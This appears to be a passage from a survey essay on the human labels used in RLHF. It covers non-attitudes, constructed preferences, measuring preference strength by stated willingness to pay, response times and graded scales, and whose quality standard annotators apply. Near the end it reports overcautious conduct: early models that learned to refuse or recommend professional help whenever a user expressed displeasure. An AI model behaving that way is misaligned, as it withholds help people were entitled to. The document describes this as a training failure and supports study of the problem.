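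## Do annotators always have a preference to report?

An annotator who gives in to flattery is at least drawn to one of the responses. Another annotator may be drawn to neither and choose one only because the form requires an answer, but her choice still affects the scores.

Choices made without a preference do limited damage if they are random. Suppose 30% of annotators have no opinion about a pair and pick at random, while 90% of the others pick A. A then wins 78% of the comparisons (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%). The fitted score difference shrinks from 2.2 to 1.3, but A still scores higher. Now suppose the annotators without an opinion always pick the longer response, which is B, and 60% of the others pick A. A wins only 42% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores B higher, although most annotators with an opinion prefer A.

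### Answers without opinions

Political scientists found that many people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. Philip Converse studied interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960 in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the ten expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

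People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had simply been changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better because they were more recent. Converse concluded that some people held fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. This explanation almost perfectly fit the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, where he put fewer than 20% of the public in the stable group. It fit other questions somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small third group who really had changed their minds. An answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question is now called a *non-attitude*.

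Badly written questions could also produce unstable answers. Converse replied that people who had brought up a subject on their own elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, used the same interviews to dispute his conclusion, arguing that someone can have a real attitude and still answer differently at different times. For example, a voter who mildly favors public housing might support it in one interview and oppose it in another.

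Annotators usually have an easier task than Converse's respondents, because they can read both responses before choosing. If one response is clearly better, almost anyone can form a preference. Non-attitudes are more likely when a developer asks annotators which of two answers about an unfamiliar foreign dispute is more politically neutral.

### Preferences formed while answering

Someone with no preference beforehand may also form one while answering. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argues that people often do this when the options are complex or unfamiliar. He quotes a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the experimental evidence about preferences best fits the third umpire's view.

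Much of that evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people rank two options one way when they choose between them and the other way when they price them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 students choose between pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
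- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Each bet is worth about $3.95 on average. The students chose the safer bet about half the time. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In 83% of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet, they asked a higher price for the riskier one. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they asked more for the safer one only 6% of the time. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because students who reversed had rated their preferences as strong as consistent students had, at about 3.1 on a four-point scale.

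Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to account for the risk. A choice has no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more. The effect was weaker but still large when 14 other students played the bets for money. These students made each decision three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third. In 56% of the cases where they chose the safer bet, they still asked a higher price for the riskier one.

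Economists at first failed to eliminate preference reversals with better incentives and stricter controls. Slovic reports that the reversals finally disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Annotators seldom have a comparable chance to learn, since they usually lose nothing by ranking the same two responses differently on different days.

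The students' choices followed one pattern and their prices followed another, so they weren't answering at random. An annotator's constructed preferences could likewise be regular enough for a reward model to predict, yet change when a developer asks for them in a different way.

### Four kinds of label

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to AI training. They argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them, and they sort labels into four categories.

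| Category | Where the label comes from | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it. | Exclude it or give it less weight. |
| Constructed preference | She forms a preference from whatever stands out at the time. | Improve the way of asking and interpret the label cautiously. |
| Measurement artifact | She misunderstands the task or doesn't read the response properly. | Fix the task or screen annotators. |
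| Genuine preference | She has a real attitude, though it may still be unsettled. | Train on it, and allow for differences between people. |

They also propose four tests of consistency. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, show the options in a different order, or check whether the annotator takes a similar position on related items. If her answer changes when the same item returns, she may have no attitude. If it changes with the wording, she may be constructing a preference, and if it changes with the order, she may not be reading carefully. Different answers to related items could mean that she has no position or an unsettled one.

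Most datasets contain no repeated judgments, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two that partly allow these tests. The first is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the source of the earlier example about the South African president. Its 1,500 participants talked to chatbots and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software converted the slider's position to a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The second is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. The prompts were things a user might ask a chatbot, and participants saw no responses to them.

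### How often people contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Both totals include pairs that people had good reason to score differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, and giving different scores to different responses isn't a contradiction. The percentage of inconsistent pairs also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count. It rose to 54.9% of 43,933 pairs when they used a wider pool with the same similarity cutoff.

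The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these pairs the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its students. A participant who rated the second prompt 20 points higher agreed with the researchers, but her scores still count towards the 35.7%. The detailed results imply that 106 of the 240 gaps were of this kind.

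A stricter count leaves 78 inconsistent comparisons, or 11.6%. In 47 of them, the scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. In the other 31, the participant rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Some of these ratings are hard to justify. One participant gave scores of 100 and 0 to two prompts that both asked, in different technical terms, how to raise a nuclear reactor's power while defeating its safety systems. About 24% of participants scored those two prompts more than 30 points apart, compared with 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs.

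In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question.

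The 57% is a share of cases that the researchers had already selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The researchers also had to infer each case's category from its content, and they usually called an inconsistency a non-attitude if they could think of no plausible reason to like or dislike a response. That reasoning nearly guaranteed that greetings, thanks and similar exchanges would count as non-attitudes, and all 18 such cases did.

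Participants may have had reasons for their scores that the researchers missed. At the start of a PRISM conversation, people saw up to four responses to their message. A plain greeting might look poor next to a warmer one and excellent next to a garbled one, so the scores of 10, 50 and 100 may partly reflect the other responses shown.

### From unstable ratings to unstable picks

Neither dataset shows how often annotators would reverse a forced choice between two responses. Suppose someone scores two responses 80 and 40 one day, and 60 and 20 the next. Both scores fell by 20 points, enough to count as inconsistent, but she would pick the first response on either day. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider demands more thought than a ranking and adds noise to each person's scores. But if two responses are almost equally good, a change of a few points could reverse the choice.

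Developers could directly measure how often annotators change their picks by showing them some of the same pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items between the two showings of a pair. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

Even then, repeating a comparison once would miss many non-attitudes. An annotator who flips a coin between two responses will pick the same one again half the time, and one who has no opinion but always picks the longer response will pick the same one every time.

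### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms participants flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each participant and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random set of her ratings

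where the variance measures how spread out the ratings are. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because her ratings within the theme vary as much as her ratings of unrelated prompts.

However, this ratio compares ratings of different prompts. A participant who thinks that some questions about privacy are harmless and others are dangerous will have a high ratio, even if she would give the same ratings if asked again. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts with many levels of harm, so a careful participant could easily look inconsistent.

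Participants with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. The paper's summary presents this difference as the effect of filtering. But if the two halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half, those above the median, would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

To count the flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five participants and took the majority view, treating 50 as the line between harmless and harmful. Compared with draws from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. If so, removing the less consistent half changed 17 verdicts, or about 11%. Removing a random half of the participants might also have changed some verdicts,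 but the paper doesn't report how many.

The analysis suggests that verdicts on borderline prompts depend on which annotators are in the pool, but the changed verdicts aren't necessarily better. Since the participants with high ratios were more lenient, filtering them out could remove a point of view along with any noise. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or weighting annotators this way improves a reward model, and they call it an open question.

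Developers also could not easily screen for these participants, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio.

### Could a better noise model fix this?

One objection is that developers already have statistical tools for unreliable labels. An extended Bradley–Terry model can estimate how reliable each annotator is and how ambiguous each item is, and correct for both. In the first example above, a developer who knew that 30% of the picks were random could remove them and recover the 90% rate among people with opinions: (78% − 15%) / 70% = 90%.

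Research on reversals gives this objection some support. Blavatskyy's *Preference reversals and probabilistic choice* shows that a simple model in which people choose with some randomness can produce systematic reversals. Loomes and Pogrebna's *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017) tested whether randomness is enough to explain them. People chose repeatedly between bets and sums of money, and the researchers inferred from these choices how much each bet was worth to them. Reversals largely disappeared with these inferred values, but came back strongly when the same people stated the values directly. Randomness could account for the variation in people's choices, but not for the gap between their choices and their stated prices.

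Ghafouri and colleagues make two replies to the objection. First, they argue that the inconsistency has a direction, since the less consistent participants were more lenient, and that standard noise models handle this badly. The evidence is weak because it depends on the inconsistency ratio. A richer model could also include a term for each annotator's leniency.

Their second reply is that the four categories need different treatment. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, they agree that she may have a weak preference worth learning, as a random utility model assumes. But she could produce the same 75% with no preference, if she chose A for its length in the half of contexts where it was longer and picked at random in the rest. She might also waver because she can't rank the two. The rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so a formula fitted to it can't show whether to keep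 her labels, discard them or rewrite the question.

This second reply is more convincing, but it is mainly an argument for collecting more information. If a developer repeated some items and varied the wording or order of others, a richer noise model could use the results. The two sides would then disagree mostly about whether the extra labels are worth their cost.

### When people read "helpful" differently

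Consistency tests compare an annotator's answers only with each other, so they can't reveal that she understands the question differently from other annotators. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have just lost their job. One response comforts them, and the other lists the benefits they can claim. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" picks the list, and picks it again a month later and when the developer reverses the order of the responses. Another annotator takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" and picks the comforting response just as consistently. Both pass every test and report genuine preferences, but they have answered different questions.

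A question has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in the same way for different groups of people. Without it, an average across groups can be as misleading as a 50% pick rate when half the annotators prefer short responses and half prefer long ones.

Researchers need other methods to find this problem. They can interview annotators about how they understood the instructions. They can also look for *differential item functioning*, which means comparing people from different groups who answer similarly overall and checking whether the groups still answer particular items differently.

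In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated people tended to give lower ones. The instructions told participants to use their own values and gave only two reference points, a question about Seattle's weather for 0 and a request about trafficking children for 100. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether people who had often encountered abuse online cared more about the same harms or counted more things as harm.

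If annotators agree on what "helpful" means but want different things, a reward model could learn each user's preferences. If they mean different things by it, the developer should first rewrite the question, perhaps by asking separately which response is more informative and which is more comforting. If the annotators then agree on both, their original disagreement wasn't about how informative or comforting the responses were. They may still have disagreed about values, since an annotator may read "helpful" as "comforting" because she thinks people in trouble need comfort most.

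## Do comparisons record how strongly people feel?

An annotator's pick may not show how strong her preference is, even if that preference is stable and she understands the question as the developer meant it. She may slightly prefer one of two poems and be appalled by one of two drug doses, but the dataset will record both picks the same way.

Data that show only which option a person prefers are *ordinal*, while data that also show by how much are *cardinal*. The difference matters when a gain in one place means a loss in another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI system that can take either a risky action, which is usually good but occasionally catastrophic, or a safe one, which is always mediocre. People prefer good results to mediocre ones and mediocre results to catastrophic ones, but the right choice also depends on how much worse the catastrophe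 is.

### Inferring strength from agreement

The gaps between a reward model's scores reflect how often people pick one response over another, even though the scores look like measures of strength. The gaps are a good guide to how strongly people feel only if people agree more when the difference matters more to them.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs of responses for which comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. In one pair, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone picks the better response in both pairs. If 99% do, the Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a score gap of 4.6, even though the spelling error is a minor annoyance and the medical advice could kill someone.

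Comparisons that share an option can still contain some information about strength. If people pick A over B and B over C, any scores that fit must put A further from C than from B. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated annotators who always picked the option with the higher value, so there was no disagreement to learn from. With only 50 comparisons, the gaps between a Bradley–Terry model's scores correlated with the true gaps at 0.53. However, a single smooth formula determined the value of every option, which made it easier to generalize from one comparison to another. They also point out that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, it gives no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

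### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem using two models that answer three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, which is worth 0.2 units per prompt. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is better overall by 99.6 units.

No algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferred of the available models, however many comparisons it has. To prove this, suppose there are only two models, one of which answers a medical question better while the other writes a better poem. Two developers agree on which response is better in each case, but one cares more about medicine and the other more about poetry, so they prefer different models. Because their comparisons are identical, any algorithm must select the same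 model for both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them.

The theorem shows only that no algorithm can always succeed, so one may still succeed often. The proof also treats each pick as fixed rather than partly random. If annotators sometimes picked the worse response, and did so less often the more the difference mattered, a developer with enough repeated picks could work out the strength of their preferences from the pick rates. The case against relying on the Bradley–Terry formula therefore also depends on the spelling example and on the fact that most datasets have only one pick per pair.

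Training involves trade-offs of this kind. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model by direct preference optimization. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the comparisons the loss ended higher than it started.

To make these trade-offs well, a developer needs scores that use the same unit on every prompt, so that one improvement of 5 is worth five improvements of 1. The scores don't need a fixed zero.

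### Asking what an improvement is worth

Economists often measure the strength of a preference by *willingness to pay*, the most a person would give up to get what she prefers. Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers and collected more than 25,000 such judgments on pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. A labeler put the better response on top and entered the most she would spend to get it instead of the other. For some pairs, labelers instead valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Each item reportedly took about 6 to 10% longer than a simple comparison.

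In one pair with a high value (6.34), one response listed common data structures and the other was only the error message "#NAME?". In a pair with a low value (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative.

To train on these values, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with

loss = (score of the better response − score of the worse response − stated value)²

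so that a stated value of 6 pushes the score gap towards 6. On pairs held out from training, this model's mean squared error in predicting the stated values was 55.9% lower than that of a model trained on picks alone. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because only one of the two models had learned from such values, and it could have gained just by learning their typical size.

In a better test, labelers chose which of two whole models they preferred. The models differed on only three prompts, so a labeler could consider all the differences at once. Training on her stated values favored the model she preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on her picks. In the 48 cases where the two methods gave different results, the figures were 92% and 33%. This is direct evidence that the stated values contain useful information that the picks leave out. The effect may be somewhat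 exaggerated because the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising.

The results from training full chatbots are less clear. On held-out pairs, the model trained on values favored the preferred response 51.6% of the time and the model trained on picks 51.1%, both close to chance. When pairs with higher stated values counted for more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on values did better than the other on pairs that differed in substance and worse on pairs that differed in style. It also won 5.9% of its contests on the Arena-Hard test, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on picks. One would expect this pattern if training had shifted effort towards the more important pairs. But the results were unstable. Changing β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the original model, moved the 51.6% figure to as low as 34%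 and as high as 65%.

The method also depends on three assumptions. No money changed hands, so one is that people would really pay what they say. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier experiments in which real and hypothetical payments were broadly similar. Only relative values matter, so it would do no harm if labelers exaggerated every amount equally, but it would if they exaggerated more for worthy causes such as medical safety.

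Another assumption is that utility is linear in money, so that $5 is worth five times as much as $1. This is plausible for small sums but less so for a correction that could save a life, where a labeler can offer only what she can afford. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's values by their standard deviation to put labelers on a common scale. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, but it also removes any real difference in how much labelers care.

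They also take the developer's own preference as the target and use the labelers as stand-ins for the developer. This avoids having to combine the preferences of people who disagree, yet the labelers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a small shared set. If the target were what users want, the developer would also have to decide whether a rich user's dollar should count as much as a poor user's.

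### Timing the choice

Developers can also measure how long annotators take to choose, which requires no extra work from the annotators. Methods that use response times usually rely on the *drift-diffusion model*. In this model, an annotator gathers evidence while she compares A and B, and each new piece moves a running total up or down, partly at random. If the total reaches a, she picks A, and if it reaches −a, she picks B. On average, the total drifts towards the better response at speed d, the score difference between A and B. When d is close to zero, the total takes longer to reach either limit, so close choices are slower.

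Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas:

P(A over B) = σ(2ad)

average decision time = a × tanh(ad) / d, or a² when d = 0

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the scores rescaled. With a set to 1, the two formulas give:

| Score difference d | A's pick rate | Average decision time |
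|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

As the difference grows from 2 to 4, the pick rate barely changes, but the average response time falls by almost half. Response times could therefore reveal differences in how strongly people feel about pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

Experiments support the link between how quickly people choose and how strongly they feel, at least for simple choices. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* found that people making social decisions chose faster when the options differed more in estimated utility, even under time pressure. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, studied choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. After training on 100 of a participant's choices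 and the response times for them, their method predicted 40 further choices with an average error rate of 6%, lower than that of a model trained on choices alone.

Response times might also help when annotators differ. Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer A, with a score difference of 1, and 40% strongly prefer B, with a difference of 3. If a is 1, A wins about 53% of the picks, although the average difference favors B by 0.6. But those who pick B typically decide in less than half the time. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that picks and times together can recover the average difference, even if each annotator is anonymous and chooses only once. Their proof assumes that all annotators need the same amount of evidence before choosing. Otherwise, someone who rushes through every task would seem to feel strongly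 about everything. They tested the method on choices about money, and note that standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times.

MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 text comparisons, does record how long annotators took. Kaufmann and colleagues used it to test ResponseRank, a method that assumes much less than the drift-diffusion model. It compares an annotator's times only with each other, and only for texts of similar length, then trains the reward model to give faster picks larger score gaps. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83% of the data. On real comparisons, they tried several signals of strength and scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a test that uses different prompts and responses:

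| Signal of strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random numbers | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Annotator's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 |

Response times were no more useful than random numbers. An annotator's times typically had a correlation of 0.47 with text length, but only −0.08 with how strongly annotators agreed. However, MultiPref isn't a fair test of response times, because the recorded times included time spent on extra ratings and written justifications. Using agreement improved the score by 3 points, but this required four people's judgments of each pair, while the Bradley–Terry model had only one. The improvement from using the annotators' own labels was not statistically significant.

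### From "slightly better" to "significantly better"

Developers have long measured the strength of a preference more simply, by letting raters answer on a scale with more than two points. Anthropic used an eight-point scale early on, but discarded the extra detail before training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three later attempts to use such detail.

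For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta's researchers experimented with adding a margin m to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(c) − r(r′) − m)

One version subtracts a margin m from the score gap, with m set to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A score gap of 1.1 gives a loss of 0.29 without a margin and 2.04 with a margin of 3, so the margin makes training push the two scores further apart. HelpSteer2, a 2024 dataset paper, instead multiplies the loss by up to 3, so that a strong preference counts as much as three weak ones. A third method treats each grade as a probability. If the strongest grade is 95% and the weakest is 65%, for example, the ideal score gaps are 2.9 and 0.6.

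In all three methods, the developers chose the numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues have the reward model learn them. Their model places boundaries along the scale of score gaps and assumes that

P(grade k or lower) = σ(boundary k − score gap)

A pair whose gap is well above the highest boundary will probably receive the highest grade. The method was used to train reward models on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, which both have seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The main version of the method had the best average in seven of twelve comparisons with the older methods and two of its own variants.

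They also tested how well score gaps predict the grades that annotators gave. For reward models trained by the three older methods, they fitted the boundaries between grades afterward. The best of these models predicted the exact grade for 16% of 448 test pairs, hardly better than the 14% expected from guessing among seven grades. Learning the scores and boundaries together raised this to 30%, and predictions were within one grade 73% of the time. So even when developers use grades in training, score gaps may be a poor guide to how strongly annotators said they felt.

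Grades could separate the spelling error from the dangerous medical advice if annotators rated correcting the first "slightly better" and correcting the second "significantly better". But "significantly better" is the highest grade, so an annotator might also choose it when one response is only an error message, even if nobody would be harmed by it. The labels also don't show whether "significantly better" means a preference three times as strong as "slightly better" or three hundred times as strong.

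### Feeling, certainty, ease and importance

A measure of preference strength could refer to how strongly an annotator feels, how certain she is, how easily she told the answers apart, or how important she thinks the difference is. These can differ in a single comparison. Suppose she compares two answers about a child's dose of a medicine, and needs ten minutes with a reference book to find that one dose is too high. She is then certain of the difference and thinks the higher dose could kill someone, but at the end of a long shift she feels very little.

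Pick rates mainly reflect how easily people can tell two responses apart. Many annotators would miss a wrong drug dose, so the pick rate would be closer to 50% than for an obvious spelling error. The rectangle experiment described earlier supports this, since pick rates depended on the shapes even though people presumably had no strong feelings about any of them.

Response times also reflect how easy a choice is. In the drift-diffusion model, the same score difference determines both the pick rate and the average time, so timing a choice is another way to measure that difference. Psychologists developed the model for tasks in which they could measure the strength of a stimulus objectively. When someone chooses between two sums of money, there is little to read, and an easy choice may also be one she feels strongly about. With long answers, how easy the choice is may not match how strongly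 she feels. For example, the ten minutes spent on the dose would make a grave difference look like a near tie.

A quick pick also doesn't show that an annotator acted on impulse. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* shows that average response speeds depend on which choices an experimenter includes. If most of the choices strongly favor one kind of option, people will tend to pick that kind faster, even if they aren't acting on impulse.

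Graded labels are harder to interpret. If an annotator chose "significantly better" to report how sure she was, it makes sense to treat the label as a 95% probability, but if she was reporting how much the difference mattered, it makes more sense to count the comparison three times in the loss. She may have meant neither. MultiPref's choice between "slight" and "clear" is especially ambiguous, because someone can be clear that one answer is slightly better.

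Willingness to pay comes closest to judged importance. The labelers were valuing answers to other people's questions, so they probably had little personal feeling about most of them, and training on their valuations favored substance over style. But certainty also affects the amounts. Suppose a labeler thinks the right answer is worth $10 more than the wrong one, and is 60% sure which is which. On average, her preferred answer is worth only 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10 = $2 more. The amounts also depend on whom she imagines using the answer. Labelers were asked what they would spend themselves, and someone without children might offer little for the correct dose. In research on preference reversals, people set prices differently from how they chose, so the amounts may also include distortions that choices don't have.

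None of these methods isolates how strongly people feel. Response times may track it for simple, familiar choices, and an annotator may have it in mind when she picks a grade, but neither has been shown to measure it when people compare long texts. Researchers could test what each method measures by showing the pair of doses to two groups of annotators, with the error highlighted for only one group. The highlighting would make the difference easier to see without making it more important. If response times fell while the stated values of those who found the error stayed the same, that would suggest response times measure ease and stated values measure importance.

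## Do comparisons record judgments of quality, and by whose standard?

A labeler who names a price for a better answer is already judging it on someone else's behalf, and many developers ask for such a judgment directly. They ask labelers which response is more helpful, more accurate or less harmful, and a labeler can answer honestly without revealing which one she likes. If she follows the instructions, her choice records a judgment of quality by the developer's stated standard, and the reward model learns to predict such judgments. The meaning of the model's scores then depends on who set the standard and whether she applied it.

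### Two sets of instructions from 2022

The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT worked from written definitions. A *helpful* answer followed the user's intention in clear language, without rambling. A *truthful* answer was accurate and didn't mislead, so an answer to why Hillary Clinton went to jail had to reject the premise. A *harmless* answer caused no physical, psychological or social harm to people and no damage to property or the environment.

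OpenAI also told the contractors which quality to prioritize when two conflicted, but this changed during the project, from helpfulness to the user for the training data to, usually, truthfulness and harmlessness for the final evaluations. Suppose a user asks how to pick a neighbor's lock, and one response explains it while the other declines. A conscientious contractor could choose the explanation for the training data and the refusal in the final evaluations, even if her own preferences about how a chatbot should behave stayed the same.

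For borderline cases in the final evaluations, contractors had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. This is close to asking about personal preference, so even comparisons made under a detailed rubric can reflect more than one kind of attitude.

OpenAI chose its contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the team looked for about 75% or more agreement with its own labels. Researchers then answered the contractors' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. A second group of contractors, who did not take the screening test, agreed with each other slightly more often than those who passed it (77.3% against 72.6%). So screening for the researchers' standard did not produce an unusually uniform group.

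In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers did not define "helpful" or "harmless", and wrote that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Workers chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task they tried to provoke the model and picked the more *harmful* reply. Anthropic favored workers who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, and it did not remove people for disagreeing. The researchers hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. The workers' picks matched the researchers' own only about 63% of the time. That agreement is poor if the researchers' standard was the right one, but they had deliberately not imposed it.

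### What developers have disclosed since

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, for answers to ten questions about objectives and human data. All the developers aimed for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely explained which should take priority when these goals conflict.

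In its documents for GPT-4 and later models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI says almost nothing about how it selects annotators or what it tells them to prioritize. For GPT-5, it wrote that it had trained the models to follow its safety policies and be less sycophantic. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 documents for Claude 4 that outside companies manage the workers who select preferred outputs and rate responses by a range of criteria. Its September 2026 system card, mentioned earlier, still lists such work. The fullest public accounts of what either company asks its annotators to do therefore appear to date from 2022, and current practice may be quite different.

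Researchers who build public datasets disclose more. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, 70 full-time workers labeled text while the research team answered their questions almost daily. Reviewers accepted a batch of labels only if at least 90% agreed with the research team's standards. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) object to defining quality as passing such thresholds, because who the annotators are also affects what a model learns to treat as acceptable.

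### A grade for one quality

On Hausman's account, ranking options by a single criterion is only a partial evaluation, and a person may prefer the lower-ranked option all things considered. Some rubrics ask only for a partial evaluation. Annotators for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a dataset of feedback on responses to images and text, scored helpfulness from 0 to 3 and were instructed to consider quality, clarity and completeness but ignore safety and moral responsibility. An annotator who followed these instructions would have to give clear directions a high score even if she was horrified that a chatbot had provided them.

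Anthropic's harm task asked workers which reply was more harmful, not which was better overall, so a useless refusal could beat a careful answer. Some early models learned to respond this way, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic's researchers blamed too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

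The developer has to decide how much each quality counts. Suppose the helpfulness labels put response A 2 points above B, while the harmlessness labels put B 3 points above A. If the developer adds the two scores, B wins by 1. If she counts helpfulness twice, A wins by 1. Both results fit the labels equally well, and nobody has asked the annotators which response is better overall. The final ranking is a total evaluation only in the sense that the developer has combined the annotators' partial evaluations into one.

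### Coyne's three roles for an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives three possible reasons why a developer should consider what annotators say.

The first is *extension*. The designers know what they want but can't read every response, so annotators judge as the designers would. If the designers disagree with a label, they have no reason to keep it.

The second is *evidence*. An annotator's verdict gives the designers a reason to believe something they might not have known, either about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about a community's views, such as whether people in a certain country would find a joke offensive. Designers who ignore this evidence because they disagree with it are being irrational.

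In the third, *authority*, the annotators decide what the system should do, and the designers must follow that decision because of who made it, whether or not it is correct. Coyne compares these annotators to a small legislature. A lone crowdworker lacks this authority, but a random or representative group might have it if the designers have agreed to be bound by its decisions.

Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels:

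| Role | Whom to choose | Wording that fits | How to check labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' labels or with each other | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare annotators with each other | A majority verdict is usually enough |
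| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither comparison is suitable | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither comparison is suitable | Depends on what is fair |

The last two columns follow from what disagreement means in each role. If 70 people out of 100 call a reply offensive, a developer who wants to know her company's view can treat the other 30 as mistaken. A developer who wants to know what the public thinks needs the 70% figure itself, and would lose it if she replaced every label with the majority's.

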